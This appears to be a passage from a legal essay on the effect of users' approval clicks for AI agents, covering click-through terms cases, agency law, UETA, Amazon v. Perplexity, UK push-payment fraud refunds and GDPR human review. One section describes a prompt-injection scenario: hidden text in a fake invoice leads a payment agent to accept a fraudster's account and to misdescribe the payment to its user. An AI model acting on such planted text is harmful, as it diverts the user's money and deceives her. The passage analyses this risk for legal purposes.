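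In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users clicked a "Download" button to get a free program. The page mentioned licence terms, but users had to scroll down to see that mention. The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that they hadn't accepted the terms. Clicking "Download" doesn't show agreement to a licence unless the page makes clear that clicking means accepting it.

The same court reached the opposite result in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017). Uber's uncluttered sign-up screen said that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms, and it included a visible link to them. The court held that a reasonable smartphone user would understand this whether or not they opened the link.

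The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, stated a two-part test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022). Terms bind a user who doesn't actually know about them only if the website gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user does something that unambiguously shows agreement. The websites in that case failed both parts because they printed the notice in tiny grey type near a large continue button and didn't tell users that pressing the button would count as agreeing.

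The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025) concerned a woman who had gone through four web pages to buy a subscription to fitness classes. The judges found no conspicuous notice on the first two pages. Even if the last two were better, they found that she had done nothing on them that clearly showed agreement. According to the law firm Hunton, one page said "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use". *That's a Wrap*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the notices didn't use the same words as the buttons. A customer who presses a button with a different label may not realise that she is "signing up".

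Less than two months later, the Ninth Circuit ruled against another company in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025). The customers said that JustAnswer had automatically enrolled them in a monthly subscription. The court, quoted in the Daily Journal, found that none of them had agreed to arbitrate, because some saw notices that were too inconspicuous and JustAnswer had not told the others which action would signal agreement.

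Judges disagree about how exact the wording must be. Judge Nelson, who wrote the main opinion in *Godun*, also wrote separately to complain that his court came close to demanding "magic words". According to *Another TOS Formation Failure in the 9th Circuit*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Nelson would have accepted a plain "I agree" beside the link. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* contrasts the two Ninth Circuit cases with *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream*, in which the Fourth Circuit enforced a website's terms the same year. The Ninth Circuit also enforces some terms. In August 2025 it upheld one company's and rejected another's because the link to them was broken, as *The Ninth Circuit’s Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, also on Goldman's blog, reports.

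Lawyers sort these screens into types. Clickwrap requires the user to click a button or box that says they agree. A sign-in wrap links to the terms but lets the user continue without reading them, and this is how the judges classified ClassPass's pages. *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues for abandoning the labels because courts ask about notice and agreement whichever one they choose.

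### Permission to act

An approval prompt usually mentions no legal terms. When Ines clicked "Yes" under `npm run setup`, she agreed only to run the command, much as the people who clicked "Download" agreed only to the download. If the agent's maker claimed that her click had waived her right to compensation, the claim would fail both parts of the Ninth Circuit's test. The maker would have a stronger argument if it relied on the terms she accepted when she opened her account, since such terms often make the user responsible for what the agent does.

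The difference is less clear when an agent shops. Clicking yes on a prompt such as "Place this order and accept the seller's terms?" both authorises a purchase and accepts a contract. More often, the agent will tick the seller's "I agree" box itself, and the user will never see the terms.

Courts would then have to decide whether the terms must be noticeable to the user or to her software. The notice rules exist because people overlook tiny grey text, but software can read it as easily as a headline. The law generally treats people as knowing what their human agents learn while working for them. If judges extended that rule to software, the kind of poor design that released ClassPass's customer from arbitration might not help someone whose agent had signed her up.

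### How far a "Yes" reaches

The law of agency covers people who act for others, such as employees, estate agents and lawyers. Its rules probably fit an approval click better than the rules on website terms do, but they apply only by analogy, because an agent in the legal sense must be a person or an organisation that counts as one. Zefang Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* quotes the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

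The analogy starts with actual authority. Human agents have actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal (the person they work for) has said or done, that the principal wants them to do it. Their authority includes whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. To decide how far it extends, courts look at how a reasonable person in the agent's position, knowing what the agent knew, would have understood the instruction.

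Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI tool for running shoes under $100 and gets a pair that costs £250. A human assistant who did this would have had no actual authority to buy them. But if the assistant had first shown the employer the £250 pair and the employer had nodded, the nod would normally have extended the assistant's authority to cover the purchase.

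The exception would be an assistant who had good reason to think the employer hadn't looked. This matters for approval prompts because makers have good evidence that users often don't look. Someone could therefore argue that a reasonable agent wouldn't treat a routine "Yes" as overriding an explicit price limit, and would mention the conflict before buying. One could reply that principals are responsible for giving clear instructions, and that no agent could work if it had to doubt every approval. That reply seems right for a prompt that reads "This costs £250, which is over your limit of $100", but it is much weaker for a prompt that shows a price in another currency and leaves the user to notice that it is over the limit.

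Agency law would limit standing permissions much as Dougherty's account of scope does. An employee with general permission to run Python wouldn't reasonably think it included deleting the company's records. A principal can also withdraw a human agent's authority at any time.

Authority is less useful for deciding who should pay for Ines's database. Someone who tells a removal firm to carry a piano downstairs has authorised the job, but hasn't agreed to the firm dropping the piano. Human agents owe their principals reasonable care even when following instructions exactly. So even if Ines fully authorised the command, her click wouldn't excuse a careless mistake under agency law.

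### What the seller can rely on

Principals sometimes have to honour deals they never authorised. Under the rule of apparent authority, a deal binds the principal if something the principal said or did led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. For example, a company that gives someone the title "purchasing manager" may have to pay for what that person orders, even if it had privately told them to buy nothing without asking.

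An approval click can't create apparent authority with a seller, because the seller never sees it. Giving the agent a shop login and a saved bank card might, but many sellers won't know that an agent is involved. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* quotes Meta as saying that web browsing by its assistant Muse "will appear as your activity". A seller who sees an ordinary customer session thinks it is dealing with the customer, so it has no belief about an agent's authority.

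That is unlikely to help the user. She made the seller's belief possible by handing over her login, and courts are reluctant to let people deny an impression they helped create. The user has a better argument if the seller knew about the agent and its limits. If the agent had told the seller that its budget was $100, the seller couldn't reasonably believe the agent had permission to spend £250.

### Approving something afterwards

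A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means approving it afterwards. Keeping and using something that an agent bought without permission often counts as ratification. The law then treats the purchase as authorised from the beginning.

An approval prompt comes before the action it describes, so answering it can't ratify that action. But some agents work for an hour and then present a list of what they have done. Clicking "Accept" on that list could be ratification, as could keeping the changes and building on them.

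Ratification generally requires knowing the material facts, meaning the ones that would matter to the decision. If the list says "Ordered tyres" and omits the size, accepting it wouldn't ratify an order for the wrong size. The American Law Institute's summary makes an exception for people who know they lack information and go ahead anyway, because they have chosen to take the risk. A court may conclude that someone made this choice if they knew enough to make a reasonable person look further.

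A user who knowingly accepts forty changes without reading them has probably accepted the risk. A user who has become habituated to the prompts has a stronger defence in theory, but she would have to convince a court that she had stopped noticing what they said. If the list of changes stated the facts plainly, the court might well infer that she had seen those facts.

### Laws written for automated shopping

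US lawmakers dealt with some of these problems before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program used to start or respond to transactions without human review. The act's official commentary describes such a program as a tool with no will of its own, despite the name.

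Under Section 14 of UETA, electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something they have reason to know will complete the transaction. A user who turns off every prompt and lets an agent shop therefore can't avoid a purchase merely because she never saw it. Proskauer concludes that UETA seems to make users responsible by default.

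If a person approves each purchase, the AI agent may not count as an "electronic agent" for that step, because someone has reviewed the purchase. This probably makes little difference to the result, because the order would look even more like the user's own act, and UETA attributes a person's own acts to that person.

Section 10 provides a narrow remedy for errors. It lets an individual cancel a transaction after a mistake made while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, such as a shop's checkout system, if that system gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. If someone types 100 instead of 10 and the website immediately charges her card, section 10 may help her.

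It is less likely to help when her own AI agent makes the mistake, because she didn't make the error herself and most shops display a confirmation page before taking payment. The agent's approval prompt could also count against her, since it gave her another chance to catch the problem. Proskauer notes that safeguards like these can affect who is liable.

When section 10 doesn't apply, UETA leaves errors to other law, including the law of mistake. Relief for mistake usually requires more than showing that software did something foolish. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that automated systems had made at about 250 times the market price. The software couldn't know anything, so the judges looked at the state of mind of its programmer and found that he hadn't known that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake.

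Treating an agent as a tool generally gives users less protection than treating it like an employee. An employee's authority has limits, whereas an order placed with a tool looks like an order placed by the person using it. But the tool theory assumes that an agent's developer and its user want the same thing. UETA's commentary says that the necessary intention comes from the "programming and use of the machine". Proskauer objects that these intentions can differ, for instance if the user wants a good deal but the developer has made the agent favour a partner's shop even when its products are worse value.

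Wu proposes a test for computer-hacking law that could also help here. He would ask whose purposes the agent was serving. An agent doing what its user asked would count as the user's instrument, but if it used the session for the purposes of the company behind it, that company would be responsible. The test works well for a biased shopping agent but helps less in Ines's case, because the agent that emptied her database was trying to do what she asked and made a mistake.

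### Consumers in Europe

In Europe, national contract law largely determines whether an agent's order binds its user. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about a man who booked flights online for himself and a second passenger whose name he entered as "still unknown". The airline's computer confirmed the booking automatically. The court held that a computer's declaration comes from the person who uses the computer, and that its meaning depends on how a human reader would understand it. On that reasoning, an AI agent's order is the user's order, and it means what it appears to mean to the shop.

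EU consumer law gives the buyer some protection that American law doesn't. When a consumer orders something online, the final button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, or the consumer doesn't have to pay. The rule is designed for a consumer who is looking at the button. If an agent presses it after its user has answered a prompt that reads only "Continue?", the shop can argue that its button was labelled correctly, and the user can argue that nobody told her she was about to incur a debt. The wording of the rule supports either side, because the trader must ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation but controls only its own page.

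Often a consumer won't need to win that argument, because she can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 2026, websites have also had to provide a clear online function for doing so. The right to cancel has exceptions, such as goods made to order and hotel rooms for particular dates. It wouldn't help the user in Proskauer's example, who wants a room near a conference in lower Manhattan and gets one in Queens because it is cheaper.

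A 2024 United Nations model law, which countries can choose to adopt, generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. An optional rule prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. The rule might cover an agent's order of 101 double packs of dog food for a household. It probably wouldn't cover an order of ten tyres in the wrong size, because the shop would have no reason to notice the mistake.

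### When the website objects

A user can permit an agent to act for her, but she can't grant permission that belongs to someone else. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been disputing this since November 2025, when Amazon sued to keep Perplexity's agent out of its shop. Amazon had told Perplexity that the agent wasn't welcome. The agent, the Assistant, is part of the Comet web browser. It sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step.

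In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued an injunction that would have barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and she thought this probably broke the main US anti-hacking law. She followed an earlier case in which a company called Power Ventures needed permission from both Facebook and its users.

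In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The law punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary shoppers who used the tool into criminals.

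The judges decided only who was doing the accessing, so they did not rule on whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's objection. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. They also said they weren't deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but in September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then relied more on contract law. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Meta's Muse (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). People who had sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that its continued access "violates Amazon's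 Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". In December, a judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

Amazon's message to Muse users shows how awkward a user's position can be. As Search Engine Journal points out, Amazon's complaints were about Meta, but its Conditions of Use are a contract with the shopper. A user who clicks "Allow" when an agent asks to open Amazon may therefore be breaking an agreement she accepted years earlier and has forgotten, and the prompt probably wouldn't tell her. The practical risk seems small so far. Wu says Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of people who use agents this way, but that nothing in the court record suggests it has done so to anyone using the Assistant.

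It remains unclear what else a user might face. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as a narrow but important step. In comments on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users if they, rather than Perplexity, are accessing the site. He also thinks courts will have to examine closely how much an agent's maker does, because at some point the maker becomes the one legally acting.

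The Ninth Circuit wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do. Neither the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity nor the earlier cases about website terms depended on an approval prompt. A court deciding what an approval click means will have to reason largely by analogy.

### Ten tyres in the wrong size

Suppose Ines asks her agent to order ten 26-inch tyres for the workshop for no more than 200 euros. It orders ten 29-inch tyres for 190 euros, and she clicks "Yes" without reading the prompt. The table gives the likely results under the American rules if the agent is treated like a human assistant in deciding what she authorised.

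| What the prompt showed | Did she authorise the order? | Does she owe the seller? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 29-inch tyres, 190 euros | Probably, because she approved the wrong size | Almost certainly |
| Ten tyres, 190 euros | Probably not, because her request for 26-inch tyres still stood | Probably |
| Ten 26-inch tyres, 190 euros | No, because the agent bought something else | Probably |
| Nothing, because she had a standing permission for orders under 200 euros | Probably not, because the permission didn't change the size she had asked for | Probably |

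The last column hardly changes because the seller received the same ordinary order each time, couldn't see the prompt, and had no reason to suspect a mistake. The prompt's content matters much more in a dispute between Ines and the agent's maker. If the prompt showed the wrong size, the maker can say she approved it. If it showed the right size, her complaint is that the product misinformed her, and reading more carefully wouldn't have helped.

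What she does after the delivery also matters. If she leaves the boxes unopened, she hasn't ratified the purchase, because she doesn't know the tyres are the wrong size. If she sees the label and sells two of them, she has probably ratified it. Selling them would also prevent her from relying on section 10 of UETA, which was already unlikely to help because she didn't make the error herself.

Many shops would take the tyres back. If this shop refused, the European right to cancel wouldn't help Ines, because she was buying for her business. If she had ordered the same tyres online for her own bicycle, she could have returned them within 14 days, even if she had read the whole prompt.

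## Who bears the loss when a person was tricked into approving a payment?

The order for the wrong tyres was an honest mistake. In another invented case, a fraudster copies an invoice from Ines's tyre supplier, changes the account number to his own and emails it to her. She pays it herself, and the fraudster empties his account before the real supplier asks for its money. Ines approved the payment, but only because he deceived her. Banks, courts and regulators have argued for years over who should bear losses like this.

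### The victim's own transfer

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives someone into sending him money. In a "pull" fraud, the criminal takes the money himself, for instance with a stolen card number. Whether a victim got her money back could depend on which method the criminal used, because UK regulations from 2017 require banks to refund payments the customer didn't authorise, but not payments she was tricked into authorising.

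The leading British case is *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In 2018 a man who claimed to be working with the National Crime Agency persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings were at risk and had to be moved to "safe accounts". A police officer visited to warn them that they were being defrauded, but the fraudster had already persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. Mrs Philipp went to her branch twice and sent £700,000 in total to the United Arab Emirates. Each time, Barclays phoned her to check that she wanted to go ahead, and she said yes. She sued the bank, arguing that it should have held the payments because it had reason to suspect fraud.

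The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that claim. Lord Leggatt wrote that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction, whether or not the payment is wise. Mrs Philipp's lawyers argued that she had never really intended to pay criminals, but he answered that an intention based on a false belief is still real. Fraud gives the victim a right to undo the transaction against the fraudster, but not against an innocent bank that carried out her order.

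Her lawyers also relied on older cases in which a company's director or employee told the bank to pay out money that he was stealing. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect this must make inquiries before paying. Leggatt explained that customers do not authorise their agents to steal from them, so the instruction may not be the customer's. That reasoning did not apply to Mrs Philipp, who had given her instruction in person.

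Leggatt accepted that if a bank knows something the customer doesn't, such as a tip from the police, it may be right to hold the payment and tell her. But Mrs Philipp knew about the large sums, the foreign accounts and the unfamiliar companies, so the bank had nothing new to tell her. Leggatt didn't decide exactly when this exception applies. He also said that whether banks should refund such victims was a question for Parliament, which had just passed a law on it.

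Under the judgment, one party can rely on an approval even when another cannot. Mrs Philipp's "yes" protected Barclays, but it gave the fraudster no right to keep her money. This distinction is harder to see in the philosophical accounts of consent, which mostly involve two people.

### Refunds since October 2024

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP fraud. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so Ines's workshop would probably qualify if it were in the UK. They apply to transfers between UK accounts over Faster Payments, the system that carries most everyday bank transfers. The Bank of England has made similar rules for a system used for large payments. The rules don't cover card payments, international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes about faulty goods. The Philipps would have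 received nothing under these rules because their money went abroad.

The victim's bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct an excess of up to £100. It then recovers half of the refund from the firm that received the money. If Ines lost £2,000 and her bank applied the full excess, she would get £1,900, and the two firms would pay £950 each. The receiving firm pays because it gave the fraudster an account, and before the rules it had little financial reason to look for accounts used for fraud.

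A bank can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023), gross negligence is worse than ordinary negligence and requires a "significant degree of carelessness". The bank has to prove gross negligence, and it can rely on only four failures by the customer: disregarding a specific warning, reporting the scam late, withholding information that the bank reasonably asked for, or refusing to let the bank tell the police. Banks can't add to this list in their terms and conditions, so a clause requiring customers to check every payment carefully wouldn't help the bank.

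The exception doesn't apply to some vulnerable customers. The law firm Allen & Overy quotes the financial regulator's definition of a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm". But another law firm, HSF Kramer (2023), points out that being vulnerable isn't always enough. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) requires the vulnerability to have materially affected the person's ability to protect themselves from that particular scam. Poor hearing might matter if the fraudster telephoned, but probably not if he sent an email.

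### Which warnings count

A bank that wants to rely on a warning the customer ignored must show that the warning was specific to that customer, scam and payment, and that it included how likely the payment was to be a scam. The Payment Systems Regulator says that "boilerplate" warnings don't count, nor do warnings that routinely accompany most payments of the same type.

This is reasonable because a bank that displays "Could this be a scam?" before every transfer doesn't help the customer tell whether a particular transfer is one. The consultancy Grant Thornton warns in *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics* that showing a message so often can also make it less effective. The customer would rarely see a message such as "This account is not in your supplier's name, and we think this is probably a scam", because the bank would have to notice something suspicious before showing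 it.

Ignoring even a specific warning isn't automatically gross negligence. The bank has to consider how certain the warning sounded, how elaborate the scam was, whether the customer was under the fraudster's influence, and whether the bank should have stopped the payment itself. The regulator adds that a bank can't make the customer solely responsible for assessing the risk just by discussing the payment with her.

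The Philipps' case could have been difficult to decide under these rules if the payments had stayed in Britain. A police officer told them in person that she believed someone was defrauding them, which is a very specific warning. But the fraudster had made his calls appear to come from the National Crime Agency and even from that officer's own mobile phone. Barclays' two calls would count for much less as warnings, since they apparently only asked Mrs Philipp to confirm what she had already requested.

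An ordinary approval prompt from an AI agent would fail this test because it appears before most actions of a given type and doesn't estimate the chance that anything is wrong. If the same rule applied to agents, a maker couldn't blame Ines for clicking "Yes" on a prompt that looked like the previous sixty. The maker could still cite a warning in the prompt that the new account number didn't match the one on the supplier's earlier invoices.

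### After the banks had to pay

Before the rules took effect, many payment firms predicted moral hazard, meaning people would take less care once they expected a refund. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) records their particular worry that a gross-negligence test would set too low a standard of care for customers.

The latest data don't show this happening. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. They rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and that rate fell to about 2% in the first quarter of 2026.

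But the rejection rate reflects how often banks think they can prove gross negligence, so it is a poor measure of how careful people are. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that one firm used this ground in over a quarter of cases while others never used it. Several firms said that the exception was hard to apply even to customers they considered careless. In a survey from January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew that the policy existed. People can hardly become less careful because of a refund they haven't heard of, so any moral hazard may become visible only as awareness grows.

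The rules' effect on fraud is also disputed. Frontier Economics estimated that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year. That exceeds the £44 million to £56 million that firms spent each year on extra prevention and administration. But UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the two sources date scams. Frontier Economics counted scams when they happened, and UK Finance counted claims when banks closed them. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to realise they were defrauded, so many claims from 2025 concern older frauds. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports UK Finance figures for the first half of 2026, when cases rose by 25% and losses by 22% from a year earlier. Delays explain this rise less well, because nearly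 seven in ten cases were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that don't exist, and buyers usually notice within weeks. Some of the increase is therefore probably real, and it came after the period that Frontier Economics studied.

The best evidence that the rules changed something comes from the receiving firms. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced theirs by at most 23%. This is consistent with firms responding to having to pay. But firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to improve in the next anyway, and Frontier Economics had no firms outside the rules to compare them with.

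Some fraud also seems to have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Between 2023 and 2025, losses on international transfers rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although the cryptocurrency losses had been rising since before the rules.

A victim's chances of a refund still depend on her bank. Across all confirmed scams, including those the rules don't cover, firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses and classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable. Differences in record-keeping explain part of the variation. In its roadmap, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to consult in December 2026 on clearer guidance on the standard of caution, among other matters, and to publish its decisions in May 2027.

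### Europe and the United States

The European Union has chosen a narrower refund. The Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) still described it as recently agreed in October 2026. The regulation will apply only after a transition period. Under the deal, a bank must refund a customer who approved a payment because a fraudster pretended to be that bank, provided she reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Banks are also liable if they skip required precautions, such as checking that the payee's name matches the account number. Online platforms that knowingly leave fraudulent content up may have to compensate banks.

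The British refund therefore depends on how the money was sent, and Ines's false invoice would qualify. She would not get the EU's impersonation refund, because it is limited by whom the fraudster impersonated. Under the EU rules, she would have to show that a bank had failed in one of its precautions.

American law still distinguishes between authorised and unauthorised transfers. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer is usually limited to $50 if she reports a lost card or stolen password within two business days, and it can reach $500 or more if she waits. Her carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. But a transfer is unauthorised only if someone else started it without her authority, so the law protects her if a fraudster tricks her into revealing her password and then moves the money himself,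 but generally not if he persuades her to press "Send".

The act also has an exception that could matter for AI agents. When a consumer gives another person the means to access her account, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. Congress was thinking of relatives and friends who borrow a card. A bank might argue that a consumer who gives an agent her banking login has done much the same, though an agent isn't a person and nobody has settled whether its maker would count as one.

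### When a fraudster deceives the agent

Prompt injection is text meant to make an agent act against its user's wishes, placed in material the agent reads. Suppose Ines asks an agent to pay her suppliers, and a false invoice contains hidden text that leads the agent to treat the invoice's new account number as already verified. The agent asks her to approve "Payment to tyre supplier", and she clicks "Yes".

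For Ines's bank, this looks like *Philipp*. The bank received a clear instruction from its customer, and her reasons for giving it don't affect its validity. The case helps the agent's maker much less. Barclays had no part in forming Mrs Philipp's plan and knew nothing that she didn't, whereas Ines's agent proposed the payment, wrote the description and read an invoice that she may never have opened. Leggatt also explained that a bank's duty of care has little relevance when an instruction is clear, but applies when the instruction leaves the bank a choice. "Pay my suppliers" leaves an agent many choices, so if a court borrowed his reasoning, it would probably expect whoever provides the agent to take care over how the agent makes them.

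The older cases about thieving employees only partly fit a hijacked agent. The agent is no longer serving Ines, which suggests that it is acting outside the authority she gave it. But it also resembles an honest bookkeeper fooled by a fraudster, and payments made by such a bookkeeper normally bind the employer.

The table shows how the refund rules would probably treat a domestic bank transfer from a consumer's personal account.

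| How the payment happened | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used her stolen password | Refund, as unauthorised | Refund above a small limit |
| She approved it after the agent misdescribed it | Probably a refund, as an APP scam | Probably none, since she approved it |
| The agent paid under a standing permission without asking her | Unclear, since nobody deceived *her* | Unclear, and harder if she gave the agent her login |

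The last row is the awkward one because the British rules protect a consumer who was tricked into authorising a payment, and here the fraudster deceived only her software. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank in December 2026, examines who should bear the loss in such cases and argues that regulation hasn't caught up. Oddly, a user who clicks "Yes" on an approval prompt with a false description might then get a refund that she could lose by letting the agent pay on its own, even if she checked the payment no more carefully when she clicked.

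Where the refund rules apply, the two banks pay and the agent's maker doesn't. Banks already complain that social media and phone companies don't help refund victims, although UK Finance says 58% of APP cases start online. A scheme that charges only the banks gives the maker of an easily fooled agent no reason to fix it, which is a flaw if refunds are meant to make firms prevent fraud.

### Why the scheme is hard to copy

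Payment firms can share losses, but makers of agents can't yet do so in the same way. Payment firms all need a licence, fairly few of them are large, and they already exchange money through a common system whose operator can record claims and enforce the 50-50 split. Thirteen firms that answered a regulators' survey handled 56% of Faster Payments transactions. Refunds came to about £250 million in the year to March 2026, or roughly £4.50 per UK adult if banks passed on the whole cost. But anyone can publish an agent, including volunteers who give it away and have no money to pay claims.

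Bank fraud is also easier to put right. The loss is a sum of money, and somebody could have closed the receiving account. When Ines's agent emptied her database, no fraudster or receiving firm was involved, and nobody could refund four months of work. Even if a hidden instruction had caused the deletion, experts might disagree about what the data was worth. A cap of £85,000 covers more than 99% of eligible APP claims, but no one has comparable figures for damage by agents.

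The rule about warnings would be much easier to copy because it needs no common fund. It only stops a firm from using a routine message as proof that the customer was careless. The drawback is that the firm must detect trouble, without too many false alarms, before it can give a warning that counts against the customer. Banks do this by comparing a payment with millions of others. Makers of agents have started to do something similar with automated review, although a well-disguised invoice may be harder to recognise than the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

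### What regulators have said about agents

British regulators have asked whether payments by AI agents need new rules, but have not yet made any. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", as Payment Expert (2026) reported. Until then it had preferred to apply existing rules to new technology. In July the Treasury began a wider consultation on payment law, which closed on 6 October. The law firm Ashfords says in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* that the Treasury asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agents.

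According to A&O Shearman, the UK government has confirmed that it will remove the requirement for strong customer authentication from legislation so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write more flexible rules. UK and EU rules require this authentication when someone starts an electronic payment. The payer usually has to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers this poorly suited to an agent that makes many payments for one person.

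New rules could let a user authenticate once, for instance by setting a budget and a list of approved payees, instead of confirming each payment. This would spare her many prompts but make the unclear case in the table much more common. Regulators will therefore have to decide whether she has authorised a payment that is within the budget but goes to a fraudster. A fingerprint check wouldn't settle this, because it only confirms who gave the order. Barclays knew Mrs Philipp was giving the order when she stood in its branch, but that didn't protect her savings.

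## When does a human sign-off count as human oversight?

A fingerprint can prove that Ines gave an order, but not that she looked at what she was ordering. European data protection law has to make the same distinction when a company uses software to evaluate people and has an employee confirm the result. If the employee confirms it without actually reviewing it, the law treats the decision as made by the software alone.

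Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Typical examples are automatically refusing an online loan application and rejecting job applicants with no human involved. A company may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

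The consent exception is awkward because it lets a click by the person affected replace review by somebody else, and that person may give the click no more thought than they would give a cookie banner.

### A token reviewer

Companies can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having a person press a button at the end of the process, according to joint guidelines that Europe's regulators finalised in 2018. As Metikoš (2023) summarises the guidelines in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Dutch for "Explain it to me one more time"), human involvement has to be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have both the power and the ability to change the decision.

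Spain's regulator, the AEPD, takes the same position. According to its *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and routinely applying a computer-generated profile without influencing the result doesn't count as involvement. The reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and the company's risk assessment of the system should record how far people are involved and at what stage.

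### The score that decided the loan

The CJEU's main ruling on Article 22 concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor credit score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

The CJEU held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, that a credit agency's calculation of a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the bank couldn't explain it without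 knowing how it was calculated. They described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

The ruling depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so it doesn't turn every influential recommendation into a decision. The judges didn't define meaningful review or ask how carefully bank staff had read the applications. Careful staff might also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, because the score is a good guide. *SCHUFA* therefore tests how much the software influences the outcome, not how diligent the reviewer is. An agent whose users approve 97% of its requests has a great deal of influence by that measure, even if a careful user would have approved most of them too.

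### Two employees in Cracow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at the reviewers themselves in April 2023, when it decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. In one case, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software only detected possible fraud and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. Internal rules required them to look at other facts as well as the software's findings.

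According to the law firm De Clercq, a lower court had accepted a unanimous decision by two employees as "meaningful human intervention".

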